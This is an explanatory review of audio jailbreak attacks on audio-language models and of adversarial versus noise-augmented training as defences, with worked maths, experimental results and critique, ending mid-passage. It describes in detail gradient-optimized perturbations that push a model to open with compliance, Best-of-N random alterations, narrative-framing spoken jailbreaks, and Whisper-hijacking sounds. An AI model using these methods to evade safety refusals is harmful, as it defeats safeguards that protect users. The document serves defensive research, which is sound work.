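# Adversarial and Noise-Augmented Training of Audio Encoders Against Jailbreak Perturbations

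## How audio reaches a language model, and what perturbation training tries to fix

An audio-language model is a large language model that accepts sound without a separate transcription step. Its audio encoder, a neural network, turns a recording into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), which the language model processes together with any written text. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, but people find inputs, known as jailbreaks, that make the models comply. With audio, a change to the signal that a listener barely notices can be enough to jailbreak a model, even without clever wording.

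Adversarial training and noise-augmented training both aim to make a model more robust to altered audio. In adversarial training, the developer computes a small change to each training recording that damages the current model's output, then trains the model to give the correct output anyway. In noise-augmented training, the developer alters the recordings at random, by adding noise or echo or by changing the speed or pitch. Much of the evidence on both methods comes from transcription, where the damage is a wrong word, so it doesn't establish whether they also keep a model from answering requests it should refuse.

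### From waveform to answer

Suppose someone asks a voice assistant a three-second question, "How does the film end?" Such assistants usually take their encoder from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognizer, which Radford, Kim and colleagues trained on 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the internet (*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, 2022). Whisper resamples all audio to 16,000 measurements a second, so the question becomes 48,000 numbers. The encoder works in 30-second windows and pads anything shorter, which brings the total to 480,000 numbers, nine tenths of them padding.

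The waveform then becomes a log-mel spectrogram, a table of how much energy the sound has in each frequency band at each moment. Whisper computes one column every 10 milliseconds from a 25-millisecond slice of sound, which gives 3,000 columns for the window. *DiCoW* (2025), a paper on transcribing one chosen speaker, reports that earlier versions of Whisper use 80 frequency bands and later ones use 128. Two small convolution layers reduce the 3,000 columns to 1,500 positions. A stack of self-attention layers, in which every position can draw on every other, turns these into 1,500 output vectors, one for every 20 milliseconds, so the three-second question accounts for 150 of them. In Whisper's Large size, each vector holds 1,280 numbers.

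That is more than the language model needs. *Stride-k Subsampling* (Cho, Choi and Kim, 2026) calculated that each position entering the attention layers covers about 65 milliseconds of sound, although the positions are only 20 milliseconds apart. It also found that discarding every second output vector of the Large encoder did not worsen its transcription of clean read speech. Builders of audio-language models therefore follow the encoder with a connector, a small trained module that shortens the sequence and maps the vectors into the language model's input space. Qwen2-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3, two openly available audio-language models, pass on 750 vectors per window, and LLaMA-Omni2 passes on 300.

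The smaller of the two models that Mistral AI released with *Voxtral* (2025) has a 640-million-parameter encoder based on Whisper large-v3, a 25-million-parameter connector and a 3.6-billion-parameter language decoder. The connector reduces the encoder's output from 50 vectors a second to 12.5, so the window reaches the language model as 375 vectors and the question as about 37. The model did slightly better on a spoken question-answering test at this rate than at 50 vectors a second. Mistral's team suspects that each vector then carries about as much information as a text token, the word or piece of a word that a language model processes as one unit.

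Jin, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *ALMGuard*, write the last step compactly. The audio vectors $E_a$ and the embeddings of any text $E_t$ stand one after the other in a single sequence $Z = [E_a; E_t]$, and the model produces its answer token by token from the probabilities

$$P_\theta(y_j \mid y_{<j}, Z),$$

where $y_j$ is the next token, $y_{<j}$ the tokens already produced and $\theta$ the model's parameters. In this basic design a refusal is only a likely sequence of tokens. The answer begins with "I'm sorry" because training has made that opening probable after such a request, and anything that shifts $E_a$ far enough can make another opening more probable.

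Chen, Song and colleagues (2025), in *AUDIOJAILBREAK*, distinguish cascaded voice systems, which transcribe speech and pass the text to an ordinary language model, from end-to-end ones. They divide the end-to-end models into those that convert sound into discrete audio tokens and those that keep continuous vectors, as in the example above. The continuous design is the most common by their count.

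### Why sound is easier to attack than text

Every step from the 48,000 samples to the probability of "I'm sorry" is differentiable, so anyone who has the weights can compute a gradient. For each sample, the gradient gives whether a slight increase or decrease would make a chosen answer more likely, and how strongly. The attacker changes all the samples slightly at once, recomputes the gradient and repeats.

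Text can't be adjusted in small steps the way audio can, because each token is one entry in a fixed vocabulary. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, found that the text attacks of the time failed even on cases built so that a successful input was certain to exist, while altered images easily defeated multimodal models. The failure of those text attacks was therefore poor evidence that the text models were robust. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) reported that a leading text attack took five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on images. That ratio applies to the optimizers of 2023, but text input is still discrete, which is the reason for the gap. Audio is like images in this respect, as Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues (2024) pointed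 out in *SpeechGuard* when they attacked speech models with altered audio. Models with discrete audio tokens are a partial exception, since the conversion to tokens interrupts the gradient and the attacker must work around it.

Adversarial training has to run an attack on the training data repeatedly, so it is practical only where attacks take little compute. Jain and colleagues note that one to five gradient computations can suffice for images. Attacks on audio can also take few steps, but if the language model is included, each gradient must be computed through billions of parameters. Peri and colleagues ruled out adversarial training of large language models because it takes too much compute, and tried a defence that needs less.

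### Three kinds of audio jailbreak

Suppose the assistant's operator forbids spoilers, so the model declines to say how the film ends. This rule is a harmless stand-in for more serious refusals, and there are three different ways around it.

In an attack with an optimized perturbation, the user plays the same question with a faint hiss added. A listener can still hear the question and might attribute the hiss to a poor microphone. The model starts its reply with "Sure, in the last scene" because an attacker used a model's gradients to compute a hiss that would produce that opening.

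An attacker can randomly alter the audio of a request until the model answers it. For example, they might raise the pitch, then speed up the speech, then add café chatter in the background. This requires no gradients or knowledge of the model, and the Best-of-N attack automates it by trying many altered versions.

A semantic spoken jailbreak works through the meaning of the words and doesn't alter the audio signal. For example, the user says in a clean recording, "Let's write a scene in which an usher tells a friend how the film ends." The encoder represents every word correctly, as the attack requires.

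*Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Li Liang and colleagues, 2026) classifies attacks more finely. Its semantic layer contains narrative framing and text jailbreaks spoken aloud. Its signal layer separates optimized signals from ordinary transformations such as reverberation and compression. Accent, emotion and speaking style form a separate acoustic layer. Changes to these usually preserve the meaning of the request, as random alterations do, but an attacker may choose them deliberately.

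The danger of semantic attacks depends on their wording. Chen and colleagues converted text jailbreaks into speech, which succeeded an average of 9.1% of the time on end-to-end models, compared with 42.7% for the originals on text models. However, those prompts were originally written to attack text models. Feng and colleagues tested ten open models and found narrative framing effective and quick to carry out.

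### What the attacker knows and may change

An attacker with white-box access has all the weights and can compute gradients through the whole model. An attacker with encoder-only access has the encoder's weights but no access to the language model. Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, argue that encoder-only access is realistic because companies combine open-source encoders such as Whisper's with proprietary language models. For each of three target phrases, they computed a single perturbation that pushes the encoder's output towards its output for a recording of that phrase. When they added these perturbations to recordings not used to compute them, Qwen2-Audio transcribed the target phrase exactly in 72.8% to 92.6% of cases, averaged over the test sets. The test used phrases such as "Unlock the door" and gave the model nothing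 to refuse, so it shows that the attack can control which words the model recognises but doesn't measure a jailbreak rate.

A transfer attack does not require either set of the target's weights. The attacker computes the perturbation on another model and replays the audio to the target, hoping that the two models share a weakness. An attacker with only query access can send audio and read answers, which is enough for Best-of-N or a spoken story.

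The other half of a threat model is the perturbation budget, the limit on how large the change may be. Researchers usually cap the change to each sample. If $\delta$ is the perturbation, the condition reads

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon,$$

meaning that no single sample may move by more than $\epsilon$. Ziv and colleagues set $\epsilon = 0.02$.

A cap per sample does not tell how loud the change is next to the speech. For that there is the signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels:

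$$\mathrm{SNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{P_{\text{speech}}}{P_{\text{noise}}}.$$

At 50 dB the ratio of powers is $10^{5}$, so the noise has one hundred-thousandth of the speech power. Because power grows with the square of amplitude, the noise has about 1/316 of the speech amplitude. Peri and colleagues apply the same formula to optimized perturbations and call it the signal-to-perturbation ratio. In both cases, a higher value means a quieter disturbance relative to the speech.

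A signal-to-noise ratio can be compared with a limit on the change to each sample if the recording's amplitude is known. Suppose speech has a typical (root-mean-square) amplitude of 0.1, on the usual scale where the largest possible sample is 1. Noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 50 dB then has an amplitude of about 0.0003. A perturbation that changes every sample by the full 0.02 allowed under a 0.02 limit has a ratio of only 14 dB, and its amplitude is about 63 times larger. Both count as "small" in the literature, but a defence that works against the first may well fail against the second.

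### Training on the worst change or on the average one

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard form while working on image classifiers:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

Here $x$ is a training input, $y$ is the correct output, $L$ is the loss (a number that grows as the model's output departs from $y$), and $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations. In the inner part, the attacker looks for the perturbation in $S$ that most increases this model's loss on this input. In the outer part, the defender chooses parameters $\theta$ that keep this worst-case loss low on average over the training data $D$.

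The standard tool for the inner part is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\right).$$

Each round moves every sample by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then brings the result back within the budget. If the budget caps the change to each sample, $\Pi$ clips any change that exceeds the cap. To elicit a particular answer, an attacker replaces $y$ with that answer and subtracts the step instead of adding it, to lower the loss on that answer.

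If the loss stays low for every perturbation in $S$, no attack within $S$ can succeed, but this guarantee doesn't cover perturbations outside $S$. PGD searches for the maximum loss in $S$ but cannot certify that it has found it. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images, got very similar losses each time, and conjectured that no attacker who relies on gradients would do much better. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their adversarially trained networks kept more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits, but 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

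Noise-augmented training replaces the inner maximum with an average over random changes $t$ from some distribution $T$:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\left[L(\theta, t(x), y)\right].$$

Training with random augmentation takes little more computation than ordinary training, because choosing a random change requires no gradients. Radford and colleagues trained the first release of Whisper without it, relying on the variety of their recordings. Only a later Large model was trained with SpecAugment, which masks random parts of the spectrogram.

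A simplified calculation shows how much the switch from maximum to average matters. Suppose the loss were linear in the samples, with slope $g_i$ for sample $i$. The worst perturbation within the budget raises the loss by $\epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$, because every sample moves in the direction that increases the loss. If each sample instead moves by $\epsilon$ up or down at random, the effects mostly cancel and the typical change is $\epsilon \sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2}$. With 48,000 slopes of equal size, the first number is $\sqrt{48{,}000} \approx 219$ times the second. Real models are not linear and their slopes are unequal, so the factor is only illustrative, but optimized noise was also far more effective in Peri and colleagues' tests, where jailbreaks succeeded on over 90% of requests with optimized noise and at most 5% with random noise of similar loudness. Even a large amount of random training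 noise can therefore contain almost nothing like an optimized perturbation. Best-of-N lies between the two objectives, because the attacker draws at random but keeps the most damaging draw.

Neither formula specifies the target $y$. If $y$ is the correct transcript, the model learns to recognize words through interference but does not learn to refuse. If $y$ is a refusal, training directly teaches the model to refuse the jailbreak. A semantic spoken jailbreak has no perturbation, so keeping the output stable under small changes to the signal only preserves the attacker's words.

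### What the experiments measure

Transcription accuracy is usually measured by word error rate, which is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. If "how does the film end" is transcribed as "how did the firm end up", there are two substitutions and one insertion over five words, so the rate is 60%. Insertions can push the rate above 100%, as when a one-word recording is transcribed as a sentence. The measure gives every word equal weight, and Radford and colleagues warn that it also counts harmless formatting differences as errors. Standardizing the text before counting lowered Whisper's word error rate by up to half on some datasets.

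Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that the model answers under attack. Feng and colleagues define it as

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} E(\tilde{x}_i, M(\tilde{x}_i)),$$

where $\tilde{x}_i$ is the altered version of request $i$, $M(\tilde{x}_i)$ the model's response, and $E$ equals 1 if an evaluator judges the response unsafe and 0 otherwise. The evaluator is often another language model, and the details differ between studies. Peri and colleagues count a success only if the response is both unsafe and relevant to the question, and they leave out requests that the model already answered unsafely before the attack. Ziv and colleagues use the same name for an exact match with the target phrase.

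The safety rate, the share of responses judged not unsafe, can overstate the safety of a model that misrecognizes speech. In one example from Peri and colleagues, a model was asked about laundering money and gave an answer about lending it. That response is safe, but it is little evidence of whether the model would have refused had it recognized the word. Noise that ruins recognition can raise the safety rate in the same way.

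A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, but its benign refusal rate, the share of harmless requests it refuses, is 100%. If a defence lowers the attack success rate but raises the benign refusal rate, the model may have learned little about telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

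## Speech recognizers trained on noisy audio, tested with optimized noise

Developers already train speech recognizers on noisy recordings so that they work in cars and kitchens. If this training also protected against optimized perturbations, developers could avoid the heavy computation of running an attack during training, and audio-language models would get some protection from the encoders they reuse. Researchers have tested this by attacking Whisper and other finished recognizers that handle ordinary noise well, and by training the same recognizer with and without added noise and attacking both versions. All of these experiments measure transcripts, and none includes a request that a model should refuse.

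### Attacks on Whisper

Attacks on a speech recognizer can be untargeted or targeted. An untargeted attack raises the loss on the correct transcript until the recognizer outputs any wrong transcript. A targeted attack lowers the loss on a sentence the attacker has chosen until the recognizer outputs it. Targeted attacks are harder because every word must match the chosen sentence.

Whisper proved vulnerable to both soon after OpenAI published its weights in 2022. On LibriSpeech, a standard collection of read audiobooks, white-box attacks worked at signal-to-noise ratios of 35 to 40 dB, where the added noise has 1% to 2% of the amplitude of the speech and a listener hardly notices it. Later experiments often allow more noise. *TransferBreaker* (2026), which attacks Whisper-medium among other recognizers, uses 27 dB as its main setting and varies the ratio from 17 to 37 dB.

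Language detection is another weak point in Whisper's multilingual models. The decoder, which writes the transcript, first predicts a token for the spoken language, and every later word depends on that token. An attacker who changes this prediction can spoil the whole transcript without targeting any particular word.

A similar attack can override the token that tells Whisper whether to transcribe or translate. *Controlling Whisper* (2024) describes a short sound that an attacker can place before any recording to make Whisper translate into English even when the operator has set it to transcribe. For French, German, Russian and Korean speech, the sound raised the average probability that the output was English from 0.0% to above 95%. *Muting Whisper* (2024) reports a 0.64-second sound that acts like the token that ends a transcript, so Whisper outputs nothing for the speech that follows.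 This sound also worked on kinds of recordings not used to compute it. It was specific to the Whisper model under attack, but an attacker could compute one sound against several models at once.

These prepended sounds fall under a different budget from the 35 to 40 dB perturbations because they are not small changes to the speech. Training on 680,000 hours of varied audio did not protect Whisper from them either. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025) studies attacks that partially suppress Whisper's output and proposes a low-pass filter as a possible defence. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) found that adversarial audio computed on Whisper-small also works against the tiny and large sizes.

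### Does robustness to ordinary noise predict robustness to optimized noise?

Whisper might still be harder to attack than recognizers that cope worse with everyday noise. Shah, Solans and colleagues (2024) tested this across many models in *Speech Robust Bench*. They measured how much the word error rate rose above its clean-speech value in 114 scenarios, including accents, distant microphones, echo, background noise and special effects. They also ran untargeted PGD attacks on individual recordings, at signal-to-noise ratios between 10 and 40 dB.

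Whisper large-v2 was the most robust English model in the ordinary scenarios, with an average degradation of 13.0 on a scale that adjusts for how badly each scenario damages the sound. The large version of wav2vec 2.0, a recognizer that first learns from unlabelled speech, scored 42.4, the worst of the nine models in the main comparison. Under optimized noise, however, wav2vec 2.0 had the smallest rise in word error rate of the nine, at 31.1 percentage points, compared with 53.6 for Whisper large-v2. Nvidia's Canary and Parakeet also did well in the ordinary scenarios, but their error rates rose by 62 to 71 points under optimized noise.

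With the clean error rates added back, Whisper large-v2 has an error rate of about 62% under attack, compared with 41% for wav2vec 2.0. The reversal therefore isn't explained by the fact that a recognizer with many errors on clean speech has less room to get worse. The Spanish results show the same pattern. Whisper large-v2 was by far the most robust model in the ordinary scenarios, but its error rate rose by 65.0 points under optimized noise, compared with 33.8 for a small Spanish wav2vec model that did poorly in most of the ordinary scenarios.

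Coping with noise does not necessarily make a recognizer easier to attack. Whisper's base size did badly with both ordinary and optimized noise, with a rise of 88.5 points under the latter, while the medium size rose by 56.6. Shah and colleagues found that larger models were more robust within most model families, and that the amount of training data had only a minor influence. Architecture may account for part of the difference. The wav2vec models use connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which scores the possible characters at each moment and then merges repeats, whereas Whisper writes its transcript token by token, each one depending on those before. CTC models were on average the most robust to optimized noise, but the CTC version of Parakeet had one of the worst results, a rise of 71.2 points.

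A single perturbation meant to work on every recording did much less damage. It raised Whisper large-v2's error rate by 6.2 points and Whisper base's by 2.7, so the smaller model was less affected here. Robustness rankings can therefore change between types of optimized noise, as well as between optimized and ordinary noise.

### The same recognizers with and without noise training

Models from different laboratories differ in size, data and architecture, so ranking them can't isolate the effect of noise in training. Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer (2024), in *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech*, kept each architecture fixed and changed only the training audio. They ran the study partly because noise training, if it also improved adversarial robustness, could reduce the computation spent on generating attacks during training.

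The four recognizers come from SpeechBrain, an open-source speech toolkit. The first, wav2vec, adds a small CTC output network to a pretrained wav2vec 2.0 model. Two sequence-to-sequence recognizers, seq2seq-5000 and seq2seq-1000, generate the transcript token by token. They differ in vocabulary size (5,000 or 1,000 word pieces) and in the language model that helps choose among candidate transcripts. The fourth uses a transformer, the attention-based network that Whisper also uses.

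Pizzi and colleagues trained each architecture on the first 100 hours of LibriSpeech's clean recordings in three ways: without augmentation, with speed changes, and with speed changes plus background noise and reverberation. The speed was 5% slower, unchanged or 5% faster. The noise came from 843 recordings of music, speech and other sounds, mixed in at random signal-to-noise ratios. A tenth of the files received reverberation.

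In tests run before the attacks, noise training reduced errors on noisy speech, and it helped the sequence-to-sequence models most. The word error rate of seq2seq-5000 fell from 19.5% to 11.5% and that of seq2seq-1000 from 21.1% to 14.4%. The transformer improved only from 19.9% to 18.9%, and wav2vec from 5.4% to 5.1%. Wav2vec had little room to improve, possibly because its pretraining had already exposed it to noisy speech.

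The attack was a targeted white-box method by Carlini and Wagner, which searches for a perturbation $\delta$ that minimizes

$$\ell\big(f(x+\delta), \hat{y}\big) + c\,\|\delta\|_2^2.$$

Here $x$ is the original recording, $f$ is the recognizer and $\hat{y}$ is the sentence the attacker wants. The first term falls as the transcript approaches that sentence, the second penalizes loud perturbations, and $c$ sets the balance between them. Once the attack finds a perturbation $\delta$ that works, it lowers the limit on the size of $\delta$ and searches for a quieter one. Pizzi and colleagues ran the attack on 300 recordings for each of the twelve models, with at most 3,000 iterations per recording, and counted a success only when the transcript matched the target sentence exactly.

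| Recognizer | Augmentation in training | Attack success | First hit (iterations) | Peak difference (dB) | Segmental signal-to-noise ratio (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec | none | 100.0% | 155 | 35.41 | 18.54 |
| wav2vec | speed | 99.6% | 343 | 29.59 | 14.08 |
| wav2vec | speed, noise, reverberation | 100.0% | 158 | 35.40 | 18.28 |
| seq2seq-5000 | none | 88.3% | 454 | 27.21 | 9.34 |
| seq2seq-5000 | speed | 86.0% | 323 | 27.46 | 9.47 |
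| seq2seq-5000 | speed, noise, reverberation | 74.0% | 479 | 23.92 | 6.69 |
| seq2seq-1000 | none | 98.3% | 107 | 41.99 | 19.37 |
| seq2seq-1000 | speed | 99.6% | 113 | 41.13 | 18.84 |
| seq2seq-1000 | speed, noise, reverberation | 96.0% | 186 | 37.65 | 15.93 |
| transformer | none | 100.0% | 19 | 56.26 | 28.89 |
| transformer | speed | 100.0% | 18 | 54.52 | 27.23 |
| transformer | speed, noise, reverberation | 100.0% | 20 | 54.90 | 27.59 |

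The first hit is the number of iterations before the attack produces its first working example, so a higher number means more computation for the attacker. The other two measures describe loudness. The peak difference compares the largest sample of the speech with the largest sample of the perturbation:

$$\mathrm{dB}_x(\delta) = 20\log_{10}\frac{\max_t |x_t|}{\max_t |\delta_t|}.$$

Every 20 dB is a factor of ten in amplitude, so the perturbation's peak is about 1/650 of the speech's peak at 56 dB and about 1/16 at 24 dB.

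The segmental signal-to-noise ratio is the average of the ratios, in decibels, for each short frame of the recording. A perturbation that stands out in the pauses between words lowers this average even if loud passages mask it, so the measure matches human hearing more closely than a single ratio for the whole recording. On both measures, a lower value is better for the defender because it means the attacker had to add louder noise.

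### How much protection the noise training bought

Pizzi and colleagues conclude that models trained with the full augmentation are more robust "across the board", and they recommend noise augmentation as standard practice. The recommendation is reasonable for training recognizers, since the augmentation improved recognition of noisy speech and did little harm to recognition of clean speech, but the conclusion overstates how robust the models are to attacks.

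Attack success fell clearly only for seq2seq-5000, from 88.3% to 74.0%. For seq2seq-1000, the rates of 98.3% and 96.0% correspond to 5 and 12 failures out of 300, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance. The attack succeeded on every recording against the transformer and wav2vec models, both without augmentation and with the full regime. The wav2vec result is the most relevant to audio-language models, because developers of those models also start from an encoder pretrained on a large amount of speech.

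The loudness figures are somewhat better for the defence. With full augmentation, the peak difference fell by 3.3 dB for seq2seq-5000 and by 4.3 dB for seq2seq-1000, so the perturbation's peak had to be about 1.5 and 1.6 times as large relative to the speech. The factor was 1.2 for the transformer, and wav2vec showed no change. Augmentation would therefore make it harder for an attacker to stay inaudible on the sequence-to-sequence models. A listener would probably hear the perturbation at a segmental ratio of 6.69 dB, but attacks on the unaugmented seq2seq-5000 already required a ratio of 9.34 dB.

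The extra computation was small. The first hit took 186 iterations instead of 107 for seq2seq-1000, and 479 instead of 454 for seq2seq-5000, far below the limit of 3,000. A white-box attacker runs these iterations on a private copy of the model, so failed attempts use only computing time. If 74% of attempts on a model succeed, the attacker can discard the failures and play only a recording that works.

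One row of the table goes against the idea that noise in training is what helps. Speed changes alone more than doubled the first hit for wav2vec, from 155 to 343, and required a perturbation with nearly twice the peak. Adding noise and reverberation to the speed changes removed the whole gain. Pizzi and colleagues suggest that more diverse and plentiful data may explain the improvements, but the full regime is more diverse than speed changes alone. Ordinary variation between training runs could also produce such a result, but the paper reports only one model for each combination of architecture and regime, so we can't tell whether it did.

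The attack's 88.3% success rate against the unaugmented seq2seq-5000 is another reason for caution. The attack failed on 35 of 300 recordings even though that model had no defence, so its search evidently didn't always find a perturbation that worked. Some of the additional failures after noise training may also have occurred because the search became harder, and more iterations or a different starting point could overcome them. Pizzi and colleagues did not test a stronger attack.

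Failed attacks still altered the transcript, and many produced a good part of the attacker's target sentence. For seq2seq-5000 with full augmentation, the word error rate measured against the target sentence averaged 14.9% across all attempts. Successful attacks have an error rate of zero, so the failures, about a quarter of the attempts, must have averaged roughly 57%.

In one example on the paper's demonstration page, *Comparative Study on Noise-Augmented Training and its Effect on Adversarial Robustness*, the speaker says, "But you know more about that than I do, sir," and the attacker's target begins "Yes, my dear Watson." The noise-trained model outputs "Yes my dear child I am afraid of the elements." The attack counts as a failure, but the only word left from the original sentence is "I". Counting only exact matches as successful attacks therefore overstates the defence if the aim is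 to keep a recognizer's output correct. It is also a poor way to measure jailbreaks, because many different answers could serve an attacker who wants a model to comply.

### Why random noise is a weak substitute

The earlier calculation illustrated that, in a linear model, random changes mostly cancel while an attacker's changes all add up. The same model gives an estimate, in decibels, of the leeway that training on noise leaves an attacker. Suppose a recognizer computes a score, such as how much better one word fits the audio than another, and each of the $n$ audio samples affects that score with weight $w_i$. If every sample moves up or down by the same amount $e$, random directions typically shift the score by $e\,\|w\|_2$, with $\|w\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$, and the worst directions shift it by $e\,\|w\|_1$, with $\|w\|_1 = \sum_i |w_i|$.

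Both perturbations are equally loud. The ratio between their effects, $\|w\|_1/\|w\|_2$, is 1 if only one sample has nonzero weight and reaches its maximum of $\sqrt{n}$ if all weights have the same size. Five seconds of audio at 16,000 samples a second contain 80,000 samples, so with equal weights the ratio is $\sqrt{80{,}000} \approx 283$. Random noise would then have to be $20\log_{10} 283 \approx 49$ dB louder than an optimized perturbation to move the score as far.

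Suppose noise training makes the recognizer tolerate random noise as loud as the speech itself, a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 dB. In the linear model, an optimized perturbation reaches the limit of that tolerance at 49 dB. The perturbations that fooled Whisper, at 35 to 40 dB, are three to five times larger. The gains of 3 to 4 dB that Pizzi and colleagues measured on the sequence-to-sequence models are small compared with this gap of 9 to 14 dB. Training with even louder noise would drown out the speech that the recognizer is supposed to learn from.

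The same model also explains why noise training can help at all. Suppose the score should equal some value $y$ and training minimizes the squared error. Averaged over random noise, the loss becomes

$$(w\cdot x - y)^2 + e^2\|w\|_2^2,$$

while adversarial training, which uses the worst perturbation of the same size, minimizes

$$\big(|w\cdot x - y| + e\,\|w\|_1\big)^2.$$

In both cases the extra terms favour smaller weights, which make the score less sensitive to any perturbation. But when all weights are equal, $\|w\|_1^2$ is 80,000 times $\|w\|_2^2$, so random noise of the same loudness penalises them far less. The random-noise penalty also allows many small weights as long as the sum of their squares is low, and an attacker can exploit those weights by perturbing all their inputs together.

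If this account is right, noise training should help more when the attacker optimizes less. Four hand-picked recordings on the demonstration page fit this prediction, though they are weak evidence. Two use the Alzantot attack, which keeps and recombines the most damaging of many random changes, and two use the Kenansville attack, which removes weak frequency components without querying the model. Neither attack uses gradients. In both Alzantot examples, the fully augmented model made fewer errors than the unaugmented one at nearly the same loudness, with word error rates of 29% against 57% and 33% against 58%. It also made fewer errors in both Kenansville examples. Peri and colleagues' jailbreak tests showed the same gap between random and optimized noise.

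The 49 dB figure is an upper limit for the linear model. The gap can be much smaller in a real recognizer, where the weights are unequal because some moments and frequencies matter more than others. If only a tenth of the samples affected the score, all equally, the ratio would fall from 283 to 89, or 39 dB. A targeted attack must also change many words at once, and a direction that helps with one word may hurt another, so the attacker can't use the whole noise budget on a single score.

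Everyday noise isn't a set of independent random signs either. Café chatter contains speech sounds, which a recognizer responds to strongly, so it can cause more errors than hiss of the same loudness, and the model may learn more from it during training. Reverberation and changes of speed or pitch transform the recording instead of adding a small independent change to each sample, so the calculation doesn't cover them, whether a developer uses them in training or an attacker tries them at random, as in Best-of-N.

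Finally, the weights in a real network depend on the input. As the attack changes the recording, the gradient changes too, and following the new gradient at each iteration can take the attacker further than the linear estimate or leave the search stuck. Whisper's input features also contribute to this behaviour. They use the logarithm of the energy in each frequency band, so a faint sound in a near-silent moment can change the encoder's input more than the same sound under loud speech.

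## Adversarial training of a speech language model to refuse: the Amazon experiment

In 2024, Peri and colleagues at Amazon measured how easily optimized audio perturbations jailbreak models that are supposed to refuse harmful requests, but they ruled out adversarial training because it required too much computation. A year later, some of the same researchers tried it. In *Defending speech-enabled LLMs against adversarial jailbreak threats*, Alexos, Peri and colleagues (2025) trained two audio-language models to refuse harmful requests while an attack was pushing them to comply.

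Under a white-box attack, the larger model gave safe responses to 71.2% of harmful requests after adversarial training, compared with 48.5% after ordinary safety fine-tuning, which pairs unaltered harmful requests with refusals. This is the most direct evidence that adversarial training can reduce audio jailbreaks, but the test included only 66 requests and didn't measure whether the model still answered harmless ones.

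### The attack to be stopped

Peri and colleagues began with 390 harmful questions and kept the 180 that two leading language models both declined to answer, which removed borderline cases. Fifteen people read the questions aloud, and the recordings, at 8,000 and 16,000 samples a second, came to 360 clips.

The four attacked models shared one design. A Conformer, a speech encoder that combines attention with convolution, fed a small convolutional connector, which fed a language model, either the 3-billion-parameter FLAN-T5-XL or the 7-billion-parameter Mistral-7B. Peri and colleagues kept the encoder frozen throughout. Before any attack, the models responded safely to 81% to 98% of the clips.

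The attacker tried to make the model begin its answer by agreeing and restating the request. For the film question used earlier, that would be "Sure, here is how the film ends." A model that starts this way tends to continue with the forbidden content. The attack used PGD with steps of 0.00001 per sample and stopped once the model gave a response that was both unsafe and relevant, or after 100 steps.

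The attack succeeded on 93.4% to 97.0% of the clips that each model had previously handled safely, at average signal-to-perturbation ratios of 62 to 68 dB. The paper's abstract gives an average success rate of 90%. On the Mistral models, 80% of the successful attacks took fewer than 20 steps, while attacks on the FLAN-T5 models took up to 40.

Replaying the altered clips to a different model worked about 10% of the time. Success rates were at most 6.0% against the FLAN-T5 models and 6.6% to 19.5% against the Mistral models. The models all had similar designs and training data, which probably made transfer easier than it would be against an unfamiliar model.

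Peri and colleagues also tested whether jailbreaking the models required optimized perturbations or whether any noise would work. They added random noise at 30 and 60 dB, tried each clip three times, and counted a jailbreak if any try succeeded. On their own models, the jailbreak rate stayed between 0.3% and 7.3%.

The random-noise control was more informative on SpeechGPT, a public audio-language model. Random noise jailbroke it on 20.3% of clips at 30 dB and 22.2% at 60 dB, while perturbations transferred from the two FLAN-T5 models succeeded on 6.3% and 10.4%. However, random noise had three tries per clip and the transferred perturbations had one. If each try had the same independent chance of success, 22.2% over three tries would correspond to about 8% per try, similar to the rates for the transferred perturbations. The transfer attack therefore had no clear advantage over random noise,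 and without the control its successes would have looked like evidence of transfer.

### The training loop

Alexos and colleagues used the same basic design, with a 24-layer Conformer encoder, a convolutional connector and FLAN-T5 with either 800 million or 3 billion parameters. They first trained the models to transcribe the 960 hours of LibriSpeech. They then trained them to answer spoken questions for 200 epochs (passes through a dataset), using 160,000 synthetic recordings that totaled 150 hours, each paired with a helpful text answer. They call the result the base model.

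The harmful requests were questions from four public collections. Speech synthesizers read each question in 2 to 26 voices, producing 6,600 training recordings totaling only four hours. Every recording $x$ came with two answers, an agreement $y_{\text{aff}}$ and a refusal $y_{\text{ref}}$.

An adversarial epoch works through these recordings in small batches. Suppose one batch contains the film question. The program first holds the model's weights fixed and changes the audio to make "Sure, here is how the film ends" more likely. This takes 30 steps for the smaller model and 50 for the larger, and each step moves every audio sample by 0.001. The program then holds the altered audio fixed and changes the weights to make "Sorry, I can't help with that" more likely. It computes the next batch's attack against the updated weights, so the model can't just learn to withstand a fixed set of perturbations.

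In symbols, the attack looks for

$$\delta^*(x,\theta) \approx \arg\min_{\delta}\; L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y_{\text{aff}}\big),$$

where $f_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, and the training then solves

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta^*),\, y_{\text{ref}}\big)\Big].$$

After each adversarial epoch, the model trains for one epoch on the unaltered helpful recordings and their ordinary answers. Training alternates this way for 100 epochs. The safety fine-tuned model also started from the base model and trained for 100 epochs, but on unaltered harmful recordings.

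The formula that Alexos and colleagues print is different:

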